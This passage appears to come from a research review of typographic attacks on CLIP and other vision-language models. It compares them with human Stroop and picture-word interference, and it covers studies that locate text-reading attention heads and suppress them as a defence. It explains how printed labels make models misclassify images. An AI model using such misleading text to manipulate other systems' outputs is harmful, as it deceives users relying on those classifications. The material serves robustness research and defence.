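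The rival explanation puts the conflict later, among responses that are ready to be spoken. People prepare a printed word for speech faster than they can name a picture, so the word reaches a store for planned speech first, and they have to clear it out before they can say the picture's name. When the task calls for an animal, "cat" takes longer to reject than "chair" because it is the right sort of answer.

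The evidence does not clearly favour either account. Rare words interfere more than common ones, which fits the response account because people take longer to prepare a rare word and then to clear it. That account could also explain a report that related words caused a delay even when people had a second to prepare the picture's name before the word appeared. But Bürki and colleagues note that several attempts to repeat that result failed.

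If words compete, those closer in meaning to a picture should interfere more with naming it. One group found this pattern, but another found that "whale" interfered more with naming a horse than the more closely related "zebra" did. Hutson and Damian (2014) repeated both experiments with small changes in *Semantic gradients in picture-word interference tasks*. Related words slowed people in both, but the delay depended little on how closely they were related. Words linked by association instead of category, such as "cheese" on a picture of a mouse, often speed naming up.

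Both explanations place the conflict after the person has recognised the picture. A few researchers have proposed an earlier conflict, in perception or in the activation of concepts, but Bürki and colleagues found little evidence for it. They also cite the finding that related words interfere more than unrelated ones only when people have to say the picture's name aloud. So a person who hesitates over a dog labelled "cat" has probably recognised the dog but has trouble saying "dog".

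### Lemesle and colleagues' test of CLIP

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-Biased Image Classification*, adapted picture-word interference for CLIP. They printed each of 150 words on each of 274 images from two collections made for brain research, which gave 41,100 pictures. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and the other 138 named narrower ones, such as "dog". The words were red with a white border, centered on the image, and small enough to leave most of the object visible.

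CLIP classified each picture using either the 12 broad labels or the 138 narrow ones. The researchers counted how often adding a printed word to a picture changed CLIP's answer.

| Printed word | Labels to choose from | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 92.8% |
| Narrow | Narrow | 74.0% |
| Broad | Narrow | 41.2% |
| Narrow | Broad | 28.3% |

In the first two rows, the printed word was one of the labels, so these conditions resemble an ordinary typographic attack. In the other two rows, the word was not a label, so CLIP could not answer with it. Some of CLIP's new answers were related to the word, which suggests that it had matched the word's meaning to a label at a different level. Other answers may have changed only because there was writing on the picture, as happened with Materzyńska and colleagues' nonsense strings.

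If CLIP had repeated the printed word every time, 11 answers in 12, or 91.7 percent, would have changed, because one of the twelve broad words always matches its original answer. The actual figure of 92.8 percent is slightly higher, so CLIP must sometimes have changed its answer even when the printed word matched it. In people, a matching word makes naming faster and errors rarer.

CLIP was easier to mislead when it had given its original answer a lower probability. The formula for when a word overrides an object predicts this.

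Lemesle and colleagues also tried captions that made the task clearer. With "a photo of a dog" and similar captions, narrow words had changed 74.0 percent of the narrow answers. Captions that mentioned red writing over a picture of a dog reduced this to between 63 and 70 percent, and also naming the printed word in the caption reduced it to 34.9 percent. Captions meant to make CLIP report the written word raised it to between 78 and 88 percent. The wording therefore shifts CLIP's answers in the intended direction, but less reliably than telling people to ignore a word shifts theirs.

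### Does CLIP's interference depend on meaning?

Lemesle and colleagues tested whether words related in meaning to CLIP's original label had more effect. They used Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors based on the text they occur in, to measure the cosine similarity between the printed word and the label CLIP had chosen before the word was added. The similarities were distributed in much the same way whether or not the answer changed. This held for all six CLIP encoders they tested, which included both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Similarity in spelling also made no difference.

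They concluded that CLIP's interference differs from the human kind, and that its image encoder does not represent a written word and the thing it names in a shared form. The first conclusion is reasonable, but this test supports it only weakly. In La Heij's experiment, belonging to the same category accounted for just 14 percent of the human delay, and Hutson and Damian found that the degree of similarity hardly mattered. Word2Vec also gives high similarity scores to associated words such as "mouse" and "cheese", but such associations can speed up people's responses. The human experiments compare words from the same category with unrelated words, and a graded similarity score is a poor substitute for that comparison.

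A shared representation need not make related words more disruptive in CLIP anyway. The printed word wins when its strength exceeds the true label's lead divided by the advantage that the writing gives the false label. Suppose the picture shows a cat, and take some invented numbers. Without writing, "cat" leads "truck" by 0.06 and "dog" by only 0.03, because a cat looks more like a dog. The printed word "truck" favours the label "truck" over "cat" by 0.20, while the printed word "dog" favours "dog" over "cat" by only 0.10, because its meaning is closer to "cat". The thresholds are then

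0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3 for "truck" and 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3 for "dog"

A related word has a smaller lead to overcome, but it also provides a smaller push. The two effects cancel here, though in general either could be larger.

Lemesle and colleagues' other evidence comes from representational similarity analysis. They tabulated the dissimilarity, 1 minus the cosine similarity, between the embeddings of every pair among 156 images. When the images had no words on them, the table contained blocks of low values, because images from the same broad category, such as faces or animals, had similar embeddings. With "animal" printed on every image, all the values fell but the blocks remained. Printing "person" instead produced much the same table. The researchers argued that if CLIP represented the word "animal" the same way as pictures of animals, printing it should have affected the animal pictures differently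 from the rest.

This method could easily miss such an overlap, because it adds the same word to both images in every comparison. Suppose again that an embedding is the sum of a part from the picture and a part from the word. Let both parts have a length of 1 before the word is multiplied by its strength s, and let two pictures each have cosine similarity a to the word. Their dissimilarity d then becomes

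d′ = d / (1 + 2as + s²)

If d is 0.30 and s is 1, two animal pictures with a similarity of 0.4 to the word "animal" have a dissimilarity of 0.107, and two object pictures with a similarity of 0.2 have a dissimilarity of 0.125. Although the word is twice as similar to the animal pictures, the main change in the table is that all the values fall by more than half. A more direct test would check whether printing "animal" on a picture of a car moves it closer to animal pictures that have no writing on them.

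CLIP's interference probably has a different source from the human kind, because the conflict arises at a different stage. People recognise the picture and then have trouble selecting its name. In CLIP, the word alters the image embedding before the model compares that embedding with any label. CLIP then picks the label with the highest score, with no later step that could reject the word as irrelevant to the task.

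### Can a larger model resolve the conflict?

Unlike CLIP, generative vision-language models receive the question along with the picture. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 47 such models 4,410 tasks in which two pieces of information either agreed or conflicted. Some were Stroop tasks, and some were flanker tasks, which require naming a central symbol surrounded by different ones. Others used realistic pictures, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard" or an elated person labelled "miserable". Many tasks also had a "squared" version that added a second conflict.

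| Task | Accuracy when the information agreed | Accuracy when it conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Colour in the Stroop task | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| Object with a word over it | 97.7% | 81.3% |
| Attribute, such as an emotion, with a description over it | 97.1% | 56.2% |
| Squared Stroop task | 59.1% | 36.6% |

Conflict lowered accuracy in every kind of task, though the drop in the ordinary Stroop task was not statistically significant. The researchers report that average accuracy across all tasks with a single conflict fell from 85.2 to 56.7 percent. That average is hard to reconcile with their breakdown, in which accuracy under conflict was at least 69 percent for nine of the ten kinds of task, so the figures for particular tasks are a better guide to the size of the effect.

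Like Stroop's students, the models did better with words. When objects had words on them, the models averaged 82.0 percent correct when asked for the word and 72.1 percent when asked for the object. Thirty-five of the 47 models were clearly better at identifying the word.

Wang and colleagues see a closer resemblance to people in how performance changes with model size. The models with openly available weights ranged from 1 billion to 110 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks, conflict lowered the performance of small models but made little difference to the largest. The researchers call this humanlike cognitive control, the ability to pursue a goal despite distracting information, and treat a model's parameter count as equivalent to a person's processing time.

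Their human comparison comes from experiments in which people must answer at a signal. The experimenter controls how much time people have to process the stimulus by varying how long before the signal it appears. With less than about 200 milliseconds, people can only guess. With slightly more, they make a mistake much like CLIP's. When the information conflicts, the distracting part determines their answer, so they do worse than chance. Beyond about 400 milliseconds, they mostly overcome the conflict.

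Controlling the time in this way matters because a slow response does not show that extra time helped. In ordinary picture naming, the extra delay from a related word grew from 6 milliseconds in the fastest fifth of responses to 48 in the slowest (Fuhrmeister and Bürki, 2021, *Distributional properties of semantic interference in picture naming*). Several things could explain this, including lapses of attention that both slow people down and let the word interfere more.

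Parameter count is still a poor stand-in for processing time. Giving a person another 200 milliseconds doesn't change their knowledge, eyesight or understanding of the task. But a model with 70 billion parameters is a different system from one with 7 billion, and it may have a better image encoder, more training data or a better grasp of the question. More parameters mean more computation for each answer, but much of it happens in parallel, whereas extra time lets a person take further steps.

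The curves are also only partly similar. In the squared tasks, small models performed at chance and large ones fell below it when the information conflicted, as people do at short processing times. But even the largest models did not fully recover their accuracy, while people eventually do, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The full human sequence of guessing, error and recovery appears only when one combines the squared tasks with the easier ones. A simpler explanation for the dip below chance could be that small models don't understand the squared task well enough to do anything but guess, while larger ones understand enough of it for the distracting information to mislead them.

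A fairer test would vary how much computation a single model does before it answers. Cheng and colleagues came close when they had LLaVA describe the picture before answering, but their prompt also directed the model to visual features, so the extra steps alone may not explain the gain.

### Two words in the same place

People can also read two pieces of text that occupy the same space. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images with two letters in each letter position, one drawn with thin, sharp outlines and the other with soft shading. In the image that gives the paper its title, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

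Ten people, who each viewed a fifth of the set, read both texts correctly in 96.0 percent of the images. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined text about as well as people did in most conditions. None read the shaded text completely in more than 1 percent of the images, even when the prompt explained that there were two texts and how to find the second. With that prompt, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave an average of 1.87 texts per image but got the shaded one entirely right in only 0.7 percent of images. Most of the models' attempts at a second text were unrelated to the real one.

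When the researchers shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels across, the outlines disappeared, and the models read between 93.7 and 100 percent of the shaded texts. The outlined text had evidently kept them from reading the shaded text in the larger images.

This failure differs from calling an apple an iPod, because both layers are text and the correct answer includes both. The human participants also had an advantage, because they had no time limit and could squint or move back from the screen, which blurs the outlines much as shrinking the image does. The models had to answer from one fixed version of the image. They could read each text at one of the two sizes, so a model that could shrink the image could probably read both.

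## Do a word and its picture share one representation in CLIP?

Lemesle and colleagues concluded from their similarity analysis that CLIP's image encoder does not represent a written word and the thing it names in a shared form, but their method could have missed a partial overlap. Materzyńska and colleagues tested for overlap more directly, without using the text encoder. They rendered class names as images and checked whether the image encoder placed each photograph closest to the image of the right word. For example, a photograph of a playground should lie closer to an image of the word "playground" than to an image of any other class name.

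### Matching words to photographs

They used ImageNet and Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

| What CLIP matched each photograph to | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| An image of the class name | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| The class name as text (ordinary zero-shot classification) | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Random guess | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The image encoder connects written words with things, since it did more than 50 times better than chance on Places365 and about 100 times better on ImageNet. But this connection is much weaker than the one between photographs and text. CLIP's training never compares two images, so it can bring a photograph and a written word close together only indirectly, for instance by moving both toward similar captions.

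Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, found the same imbalance with whole captions. They used 3,000 captions, each with a matching generated picture and an image of the caption as rendered text. Their CLIP models matched more than 70 percent of the rendered captions to the right text, but at best only about 10 percent to the right picture, or about 20 percent with a larger model. The models matched rendered captions more easily to text from the other encoder than to pictures from the same encoder, even though CLIP places images and texts in separate regions (the modality gap). They began to read suddenly, after about 200 million training examples, and learned to match writing to pictures later.

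CLIP can also read strings that have no meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues made images of 20,000 English words and 20,000 strings of three to eight random letters. Shown an image of a nonsense string, CLIP picked the right string out of 20,000 61.8 percent of the time. Given the string, it picked the right image 79.2 percent of the time. For real words, the figures were 76.4 and 91.5 percent. CLIP had probably never seen most of the nonsense strings, so it must have matched them by their letters. CLIP may have done better on real words because of their meaning, but it had also seen them more often in training.

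### How large is the overlap?

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) measured this more precisely in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*. They printed each of 200 class names, such as "tiger", on the same 96 photographs. To get a direction specific to the word "tiger", they took the embedding of each photograph with the word printed on it, subtracted the embedding of the same photograph with the word's letters scrambled, and averaged the differences. They then subtracted the average over all the names. To get a direction for the animal, they averaged the embeddings of about 50 photographs of tigers and subtracted the average over all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

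In one of CLIP's smaller transformers, the cosine similarity between a word's direction and the direction of the thing it names averaged 0.237, where unrelated directions would average zero. Despite this modest overlap, the right class was among the ten closest of 1,000 for 85.5 percent of the names. The average similarity was still 0.233 when the researchers left out all photographs with detectable text, so writing in the photographs does not explain the result. The test was easier than Materzyńska and colleagues' because it used averages over many images, carefully chosen names and ten guesses, so the two success rates are not comparable.

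How close two words are to each other often depends more on spelling than on meaning. The closest word to "petrol" was "patrol", and the three closest to "porsche" were "porch", "perch" and "epoch". The researchers also compared 150 words with a synonym and with a word that differed by one letter, such as "torch" with "flashlight" and "touch". The synonym was closer in only 13 cases. Still, for 55 percent of country names, the capital was among the ten closest of 1,560 candidates. Goh and colleagues' image-based word embeddings also reflected both spelling and meaning.

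Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, are sceptical that the encoder represents much word meaning. They attribute most of the apparent improvement in later layers to the network getting better at telling similar spellings apart, and found clear differences in meaning only in the final block of layers. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, also found that meaning appears late, but their results are hard to explain by spelling alone. They trained linear probes to recognise objects in photographs and tested them on images of the objects' names, and also did the reverse. In a large CLIP-type model, the probes transferred well only in about the last tenth of the layers, after the model could already recognise both objects and words. A probe trained only on photographs of horses can recognise the written word "horse" only if the network represents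 the word and the animal in partly similar ways.

Karki and colleagues also compared photographs with the correct word and with a word that differed by one letter, such as "horse" and "house". The two words gave almost the same results in the early and middle layers, but in the deepest layers the photographs were clearly closer to the correct word.

This overlap can also arise without captions. Gjølbye and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.234 in DINOv3-H, a model trained only on images, which is almost the same as CLIP's. Older image-only models showed no such overlap, even some with a billion parameters or more. DINOv3's training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, and the researchers suggest it could have learned what words mean from the things or other writing that appear with them in the same images.

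### Separating reading from seeing

A partial overlap doesn't settle whether CLIP's reading can be separated from its recognition of objects. Materzyńska and colleagues kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained a matrix W that converts each 512-number embedding into a shorter list. They then compared images and texts by the cosine similarity of these shorter lists.

They trained two such projections. The "learn to spell" projection brings an image of a word close to the same word as text, and brings a photograph with a word printed on it close to that word, while pushing photographs away from the names of the objects in them. The "forget to spell" projection does the opposite. It keeps photographs close to their class names and, when a word has been printed on a photograph, keeps the result close to the original. Both losses include a penalty,

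‖I − WWᵀ‖

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the rows of W are at right angles to one another and have length 1. Such a matrix can discard parts of the embedding, but it can't stretch or distort what it keeps.

| Task | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an image of a real word to its text | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Match an image of a nonsense string to its text | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |
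| Classify clean ImageNet photographs | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Classify ImageNet photographs with random text added | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |

The "learn to spell" projection has 64 dimensions. The researchers tried sizes from 32 to 512, and 64 worked best for nonsense strings. With all 512 dimensions, the matrix only rotates the embeddings, which doesn't change the angles between them, so CLIP recognizes text about as well as before. A smaller projection improves text recognition by discarding similarities unrelated to spelling.

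Although 64 dimensions are enough for reading, the rest of the embedding may still contain information about spelling. The paper describes the two projections as orthogonal subspaces, but they may not be orthogonal to each other, because the researchers trained them separately and applied the penalty only within each matrix. Better evidence of separation comes from a version of "learn to spell" trained only to match images of words to their text. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 1.0 percent, even though nothing in its training penalised information about objects.

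Removing the spelling information made CLIP much harder to fool. On the 180 photographs of objects with handwritten labels, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 77.2 percent, even though the projection had been trained only on computer-printed text. On ImageNet, random text lowered accuracy by 9.8 percentage points instead of 23.7. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by about six points, and without the penalty it fell to 12.9 percent.

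The researchers also used the projections to generate pictures, starting from a random image and repeatedly altering it to increase its similarity to a prompt. For the prompt "peas", ordinary CLIP embeddings produced peas along with letters from the word. The "forget to spell" projection produced peas without the letters, and "learn to spell" produced rough but legible writing. Across 2,000 prompts, half of them nonsense strings, a text-recognition program detected the prompt's letters about 25 percentage points more often with "learn to spell" than with the original embeddings, and about 29 points less often with "forget to spell".

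### Shared neurons and separate directions

These results are compatible with the existence of multimodal neurons. Even if one neuron responds to both a spider and the word "spider", it is possible to remove the word from the representation and keep the animal, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B. A photograph of a spider gives them activations of (3, 1), and an image of the word "spider" gives them (1, 3). Both neurons respond to both images, so researchers looking at one neuron at a time would call both of them multimodal. The cosine similarity of the two lists is 6/10, or 0.6. But two weighted sums can separate the animal from the word:

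animal = (3A − B) / 8

word = (3B − A) / 8

The sums are 1 and 0 for the photograph, and 0 and 1 for the written word. A photograph with the word printed on it at half strength gives activations of (3.5, 2.5). The sums are then 1 and 0.5, which correctly shows how much of the photograph and the word is present.

If the label "a photo of a spider" adds the two activations, the photograph and the word both score 4. Their scores are identical even though the layer contains enough information to tell them apart. This may partly explain CLIP's error, since Azuma and Matsui reduced it by changing only the labels.

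The example also shows why forgetting has a cost. To remove the word, one can subtract the part of the photograph's list that lies along (1, 3). This leaves (2.4, −0.8), which has 80 percent of the original length. In general, if the two directions have cosine similarity c, the share of the length that remains is

√(1 − c²)

Gjølbye and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.237. At that level, removing a single word's direction would leave 97 percent of the image vector's length, so it would barely affect how CLIP represents the thing the word names. The "forget to spell" projection removes many directions at once, which may be why it does more damage.

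Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found a similar contrast between neurons and directions in CLIP itself. The neurons they examined responded to unrelated kinds of picture, but some sparse-autoencoder features responded specifically to pictures with writing on them, and suppressing those features made typographic attacks less effective. Strongly activating a sample of the neurons in one late layer could push CLIP towards about 50 of the 5,000 words in a test vocabulary, while activating a sample of the features could push it towards about 550. This is partly because there were many more features than neurons, as similar proportions of both strongly affected CLIP's output. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* reports that the features in some attention heads respond mostly to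 objects and those in others mostly to writing.

### Words against colours

Two kinds of information can be separable but unequal in strength. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, studied this with a Stroop test, which varies only the word and the ink colour. They printed ten colour words in each of ten inks, making 100 images, and in 90 of these the word and the ink didn't match. CLIP chose among ten captions such as "The text says RED" and, separately, among ten such as "The text is written in red color".

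| Model and images | Right word | Right ink |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 90 images with a conflict | 97.8% | 20.0% |
| SigLIP-2, the same 90 images | 100% | 5.6% |
| CLIP, 23,338 images with varied backgrounds and colours | 99.5% | 15.9% |

SigLIP-2 identified the ink colour less often than the 10 percent expected from random guessing because its answers were biased towards the colour that the word named.

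CLIP does detect the ink colour. When the researchers replaced the colour words with pseudowords such as "GRIV", it chose the ink colour in about 78 percent of 500 images. In another 10 percent, the ink matched the colour word that the pseudoword resembled. With real words, CLIP chose the ink colour more often when the text was harder to read, 32 percent of the time at low contrast compared with 12 percent at high contrast.

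Another test shows that CLIP can choose a written word even when the word has no meaning. Teker and colleagues printed the made-up word "zarp" in all ten inks and added "zarp" to the possible colour answers. CLIP chose it every time. It had apparently matched the letters in the picture to those in the caption, which could also explain many ordinary typographic attacks. If an apple's label and one of the captions both read "iPod", CLIP can match them without representing anything about music players. But matching letters can't explain why OpenAI's linear probes classified pictures with "meow" on them as Siamese cats, because those probes never received the category names as text.

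The researchers also asked six generative models, "What color is the word in this image?", and acknowledge that the question is ambiguous. When the word and its ink colour conflicted, Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour, while InstructBLIP named only the ink colour in 28.9 percent of its answers and LLaVA in 54.4 percent. BLIP-2 mentioned both colours in 31.1 percent.

Qwen2-VL's answers depended heavily on the prompt. It named the ink colour in 31.1 percent of the conflicting images when the prompt told it to ignore the written word, and in 60.0 percent when a shorter prompt asked for the ink colour without mentioning the word. Across nine short prompts, the figure ranged from 24 to 97 percent, and the highest came from a prompt that asked for the colour of the letters. The ink colour must therefore have reached Qwen2-VL's language model, so the errors with other prompts did not occur because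 the image encoder lost that information.

### Steering the embedding

Teker and colleagues then edited CLIP's image embeddings to see how strongly each kind of information affects its choices. To find the part of the embedding that represents red ink, for example, they averaged the embeddings of images in red ink and kept only the positions that varied little among them. They did the same for each word and each of the other inks. To change an image from a source colour to a target colour, they calculated

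E′ = E − μ(source) + μ(target)

where E is the original embedding and each μ is one of these averages. The edit succeeded if E′ was more similar to the target's caption than to the source's.

| What the edit changed | Success rate | Average lead of the target caption |
|---|---|---|
| The word | 100% | +0.093 |
| The ink | 36.7% | −0.002 |
| Both | 100% | +0.117 |

The difference in strength shows in the length of the edits, which averaged 6.36 for a change of word and 2.99 for a change of ink. The ink vectors were also hard to separate because their average cosine similarity was 0.79. At that similarity, removing one ink's direction would shorten another ink's vector by nearly 40 percent.

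The comparison probably makes colour look weaker than it is. The captions used to measure the ink edits contain colour words, which CLIP also matches to the writing in the image. The researchers also note that their method would underestimate colour if CLIP spreads it more widely across the embedding.

Outside this test, words do not always override what else is in the picture. In ten generated pictures of signs and icons, CLIP favoured the caption about the colour in five and the caption about the writing in the other five. It favoured the colour for a green stop sign but the writing for a green "DO NOT ENTER" sign. The result depends on how prominent the colour and the writing are in the picture, which is what the formula predicts for when a word overrides an object.

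### Which claims about fusion survive?

CLIP does not represent a spider and the word "spider" as one thing. Its image encoder matches photographs to each other better than it matches them to written names, and a projection can remove information about the writing while keeping most of the ability to recognise objects. CLIP does have multimodal neurons that respond to both, but a neuron can take part in two representations that the network as a whole keeps distinct.

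The evidence supports a partial overlap in meaning between a word and its picture in CLIP, alongside a largely separate ability to recognise letters. Materzyńska and colleagues' matching test shows some shared meaning, although they described Lemesle and colleagues' finding of none as consistent with their own. The measurements by Gjølbye and colleagues show the sharing more clearly.

CLIP's errors under typographic attack come partly from shared meaning, as the "meow" attack shows, and partly from matching letters to letters, which requires no concept. This letter matching weakens the idea that typographic attacks are simply a result of abstraction.

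## Which parts of the network read, and can they be switched off?

The "forget to spell" projection removes information about writing from CLIP's final embedding, but it doesn't show how that information got there. Researchers have traced much of it to a few attention heads in CLIP's vision transformers. Switching these heads off makes the models much harder to fool with a written label and barely affects how well they recognise objects.

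### The image embedding as a sum

Each layer of a vision transformer has an attention step and a step called an MLP, which contains the neurons. Both steps add their output to what is already there. Apart from a rescaling step, the image embedding is therefore

embedding = P(z₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … )

Here z₀ is the class token's starting vector, a₁ and m₁ are what the first layer's attention step and MLP add to it, and so on for later layers. The matrix P converts the total into an embedding. Each attention term is a sum over the layer's heads.

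Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this sum to measure how much each part contributes directly. They replaced a part's output with its average over many pictures, which removes information about the particular picture. Doing this to all the MLPs of a large OpenCLIP model lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3 to 74.1 percent. Replacing the attention terms of the early layers also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four made accuracy collapse. The early layers still matter indirectly, because the last four work on their output.

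The researchers then searched a large pool of descriptions for those that best explained how each head's output varied between pictures. For one head near the end of the network, the top five descriptions were all of photos with a single letter, such as V or F. Other heads specialised in colours, shapes or animals. The top descriptions for a "counting" head included "Image with six subjects" and "An image of the number 10", so this head may respond to both quantities and written numerals.

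Gandelsman and colleagues also tested the model on a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Removing the heads that responded to the background raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures from 48 to 73 percent.

### When the written word reaches the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for typographic attacks. They took pictures from 100 ImageNet categories and printed a wrong category name at a random place on each. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word.

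The object probe grew gradually more accurate from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly throughout the first half of the network, then improved abruptly, reaching more than 99 percent accuracy in the final layer of every model. The abrupt rise shows when the word reaches the class token, but the network may recognise the word earlier, at the patches where it is printed, which these probes did not examine.

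Both probes generally became more accurate after an attention step and less accurate after an MLP. The researchers therefore searched the attention heads for the source of the information about the written word.

### How to find a reading head

To measure how much each head looks at text, Hufe and colleagues printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little writing. They gave each head the score

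T = Σₓ a(x) / (a(x) + b(x))

where a(x) is the total weight the head gives to the patches with text when it updates the class token for picture x, and b(x) is the weight it gives to all the other patches. The weight that the class token gives to itself does not count. Suppose a head gives 0.60 to the class token, 0.30 to the text and 0.10 to the rest of the picture. That picture then adds 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, to the score. A head that spread its attention evenly over 14 rows of patches, with text in the bottom two, would get only 0.14.

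Most heads showed no preference for the text. In the smallest model, ViT-B, a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers with these heads.

A high score doesn't prove that a head reads, since a head that always attends to the bottom of the picture would also score high. The researchers therefore switched heads off one at a time, from the highest score down. They skipped any head if switching it off didn't improve accuracy on pictures with a wrong name, and left the others off. They stopped before the drop in accuracy on clean pictures reached one percentage point, or after skipping ten heads in a row. Switching a head off set its contribution to the class token to zero but left its effect on the image patches unchanged.

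### What happens without the reading heads

The table shows the results for five OpenCLIP models, from the smallest to the largest.

| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy with a wrong name, before | Accuracy with a wrong name, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
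| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

The models regained 17 to 22 percentage points of accuracy on the attacked pictures and lost less than one on the clean ones. The procedure limits the loss on clean pictures, so the gain is the more informative result. On two other image collections, the loss on clean pictures was sometimes larger, up to 1.7 points. On Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs of objects with handwritten labels, the gains ranged from 9 to 31 points.

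Hufe and colleagues report removing at most 10.1 percent of a model's attention heads. That figure is for ViT-L and is based on 12 heads in each of its 24 layers. The model has 16 per layer, so the share is actually 7.6 percent.

They also tested the heads' role without removing them. In each chosen head, they set the weight on the class token to a number α and shared the rest among the patches in the original proportions:

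(α, (1 − α) · a/(a + b), (1 − α) · b/(a + b))

The three entries are the weights on the class token, the text and the rest of the picture. In the earlier example, setting α to 0.9 reduces the weight on the text from 0.30 to 0.075, and setting it to 0 raises that weight to 0.75. As the researchers increased α, the models assigned less probability to the written word and more to the object, and lowering α had the opposite effect. These results are direct evidence that these heads carry the word from the patches to the class token.

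The highest-scoring head in ViT-B makes a similar adjustment by itself. It puts most of its weight on the class token when the picture contains no writing and shifts weight to the patches when it does. The total weight on the patches separated pictures with an added word from ordinary ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.887, where 1 is perfect. Some of the ordinary pictures with high weights contained watermarks or copyright tags.

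The models lost much of their ability to read. In a standard test, they had to match a picture of a word to the right entry in a short list. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 percent, and ViT-bigG's from 74.8 to 54.5 percent. ViT-bigG, the largest model, could still read more than half the words, so some information about writing must reach the class token by other routes. That may also be why accuracy on attacked pictures did not fully recover.

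Removing the reading heads also worked on a medical model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. On one set of pictures, misleading text lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4 percent.

Hufe and colleagues tested a simpler defence, which used a separate program to find and blur the writing in each attacked ImageNet picture. In all five models, this gave higher accuracy than removing heads. But the program has to process every new picture, and we can't learn anything about how CLIP reads from its success.

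### Finding the heads without labels

Hufe and colleagues needed labelled pictures to decide which heads to remove. Two studies from a group at the University of Virginia select heads without them. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, also consider what information a head takes from each patch. They choose a direction in the head's output space and calculate Vⱼ, the amount of that direction that patch j supplies. The head's total output in that direction is F = ΣAⱼVⱼ, where Aⱼ is the weight on patch j. If sⱼ is the raw attention score from which the network calculates that weight, the effect of a small increase in sⱼ is

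∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F)

The result is large and positive for a patch that gets a lot of attention and supplies much more of the direction than the head's weighted average. The researchers keep only the positive values and average them separately over patches with and without text. The head's score is

text average / (text average + average for the other patches)

A score of 0.5 means no preference. The method needs no training because the directions are random. Few of them can correspond to anything recognisable, but the method averages over 16 directions for each dimension of the head's output. In repeated runs with new random directions, the final accuracies usually varied by less than a percentage point.

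They used 1,280 unlabelled pictures with text added along one edge, and examined only the last fifth of the layers. In each of these layers, they selected the heads that scored more than one standard deviation above the layer's average. This took less than a minute per model. They then set α to 1 in the selected heads, so that the class token received nothing from the patches through those heads.

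The next table compares this method with earlier repairs, with results averaged over five OpenCLIP models. Defense-Prefix, by Azuma and Matsui, adds an artificial word to the labels.

| Repair | Their 1,000 photographs of tagged objects | Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs | Pictures with realistic added writing | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
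| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

On the tagged objects, the share of answers that named the written word fell from 38.0 to 17.4 percent. A few heads accounted for much of the improvement. In ViT-H, switching off four heads raised accuracy on these photographs from 53.4 to 66.5 percent. Switching off 15 raised it to 76.3 percent, and switching off 24 gave no further gain.

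The group's later study, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, used no labels but required some training. The researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained a separate set of sparse features for each head in the last fifth of the layers. They used these features to find the reading heads in two ways. The first applied much the same text score to the features instead of to random directions. The second took the pictures that most activate a feature and measured how similar their CLIP embeddings are. The pictures for a Siamese cat feature resemble one another, whereas those for a lettering feature may have only the writing in common. Heads whose features mostly respond to dissimilar pictures are therefore likely to be reading heads.

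The second way raised ViT-H's accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs from 39.4 to 86.2 percent, the study's largest gain. The average gain over five models was 36.8 percentage points on those photographs and between 14.8 and 17.6 points on three other sets. Clean accuracy fell by one point on average, but by 3.3 points in ViT-bigG. The researchers reduced that loss to 0.4 points by switching off a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output for pictures without text.

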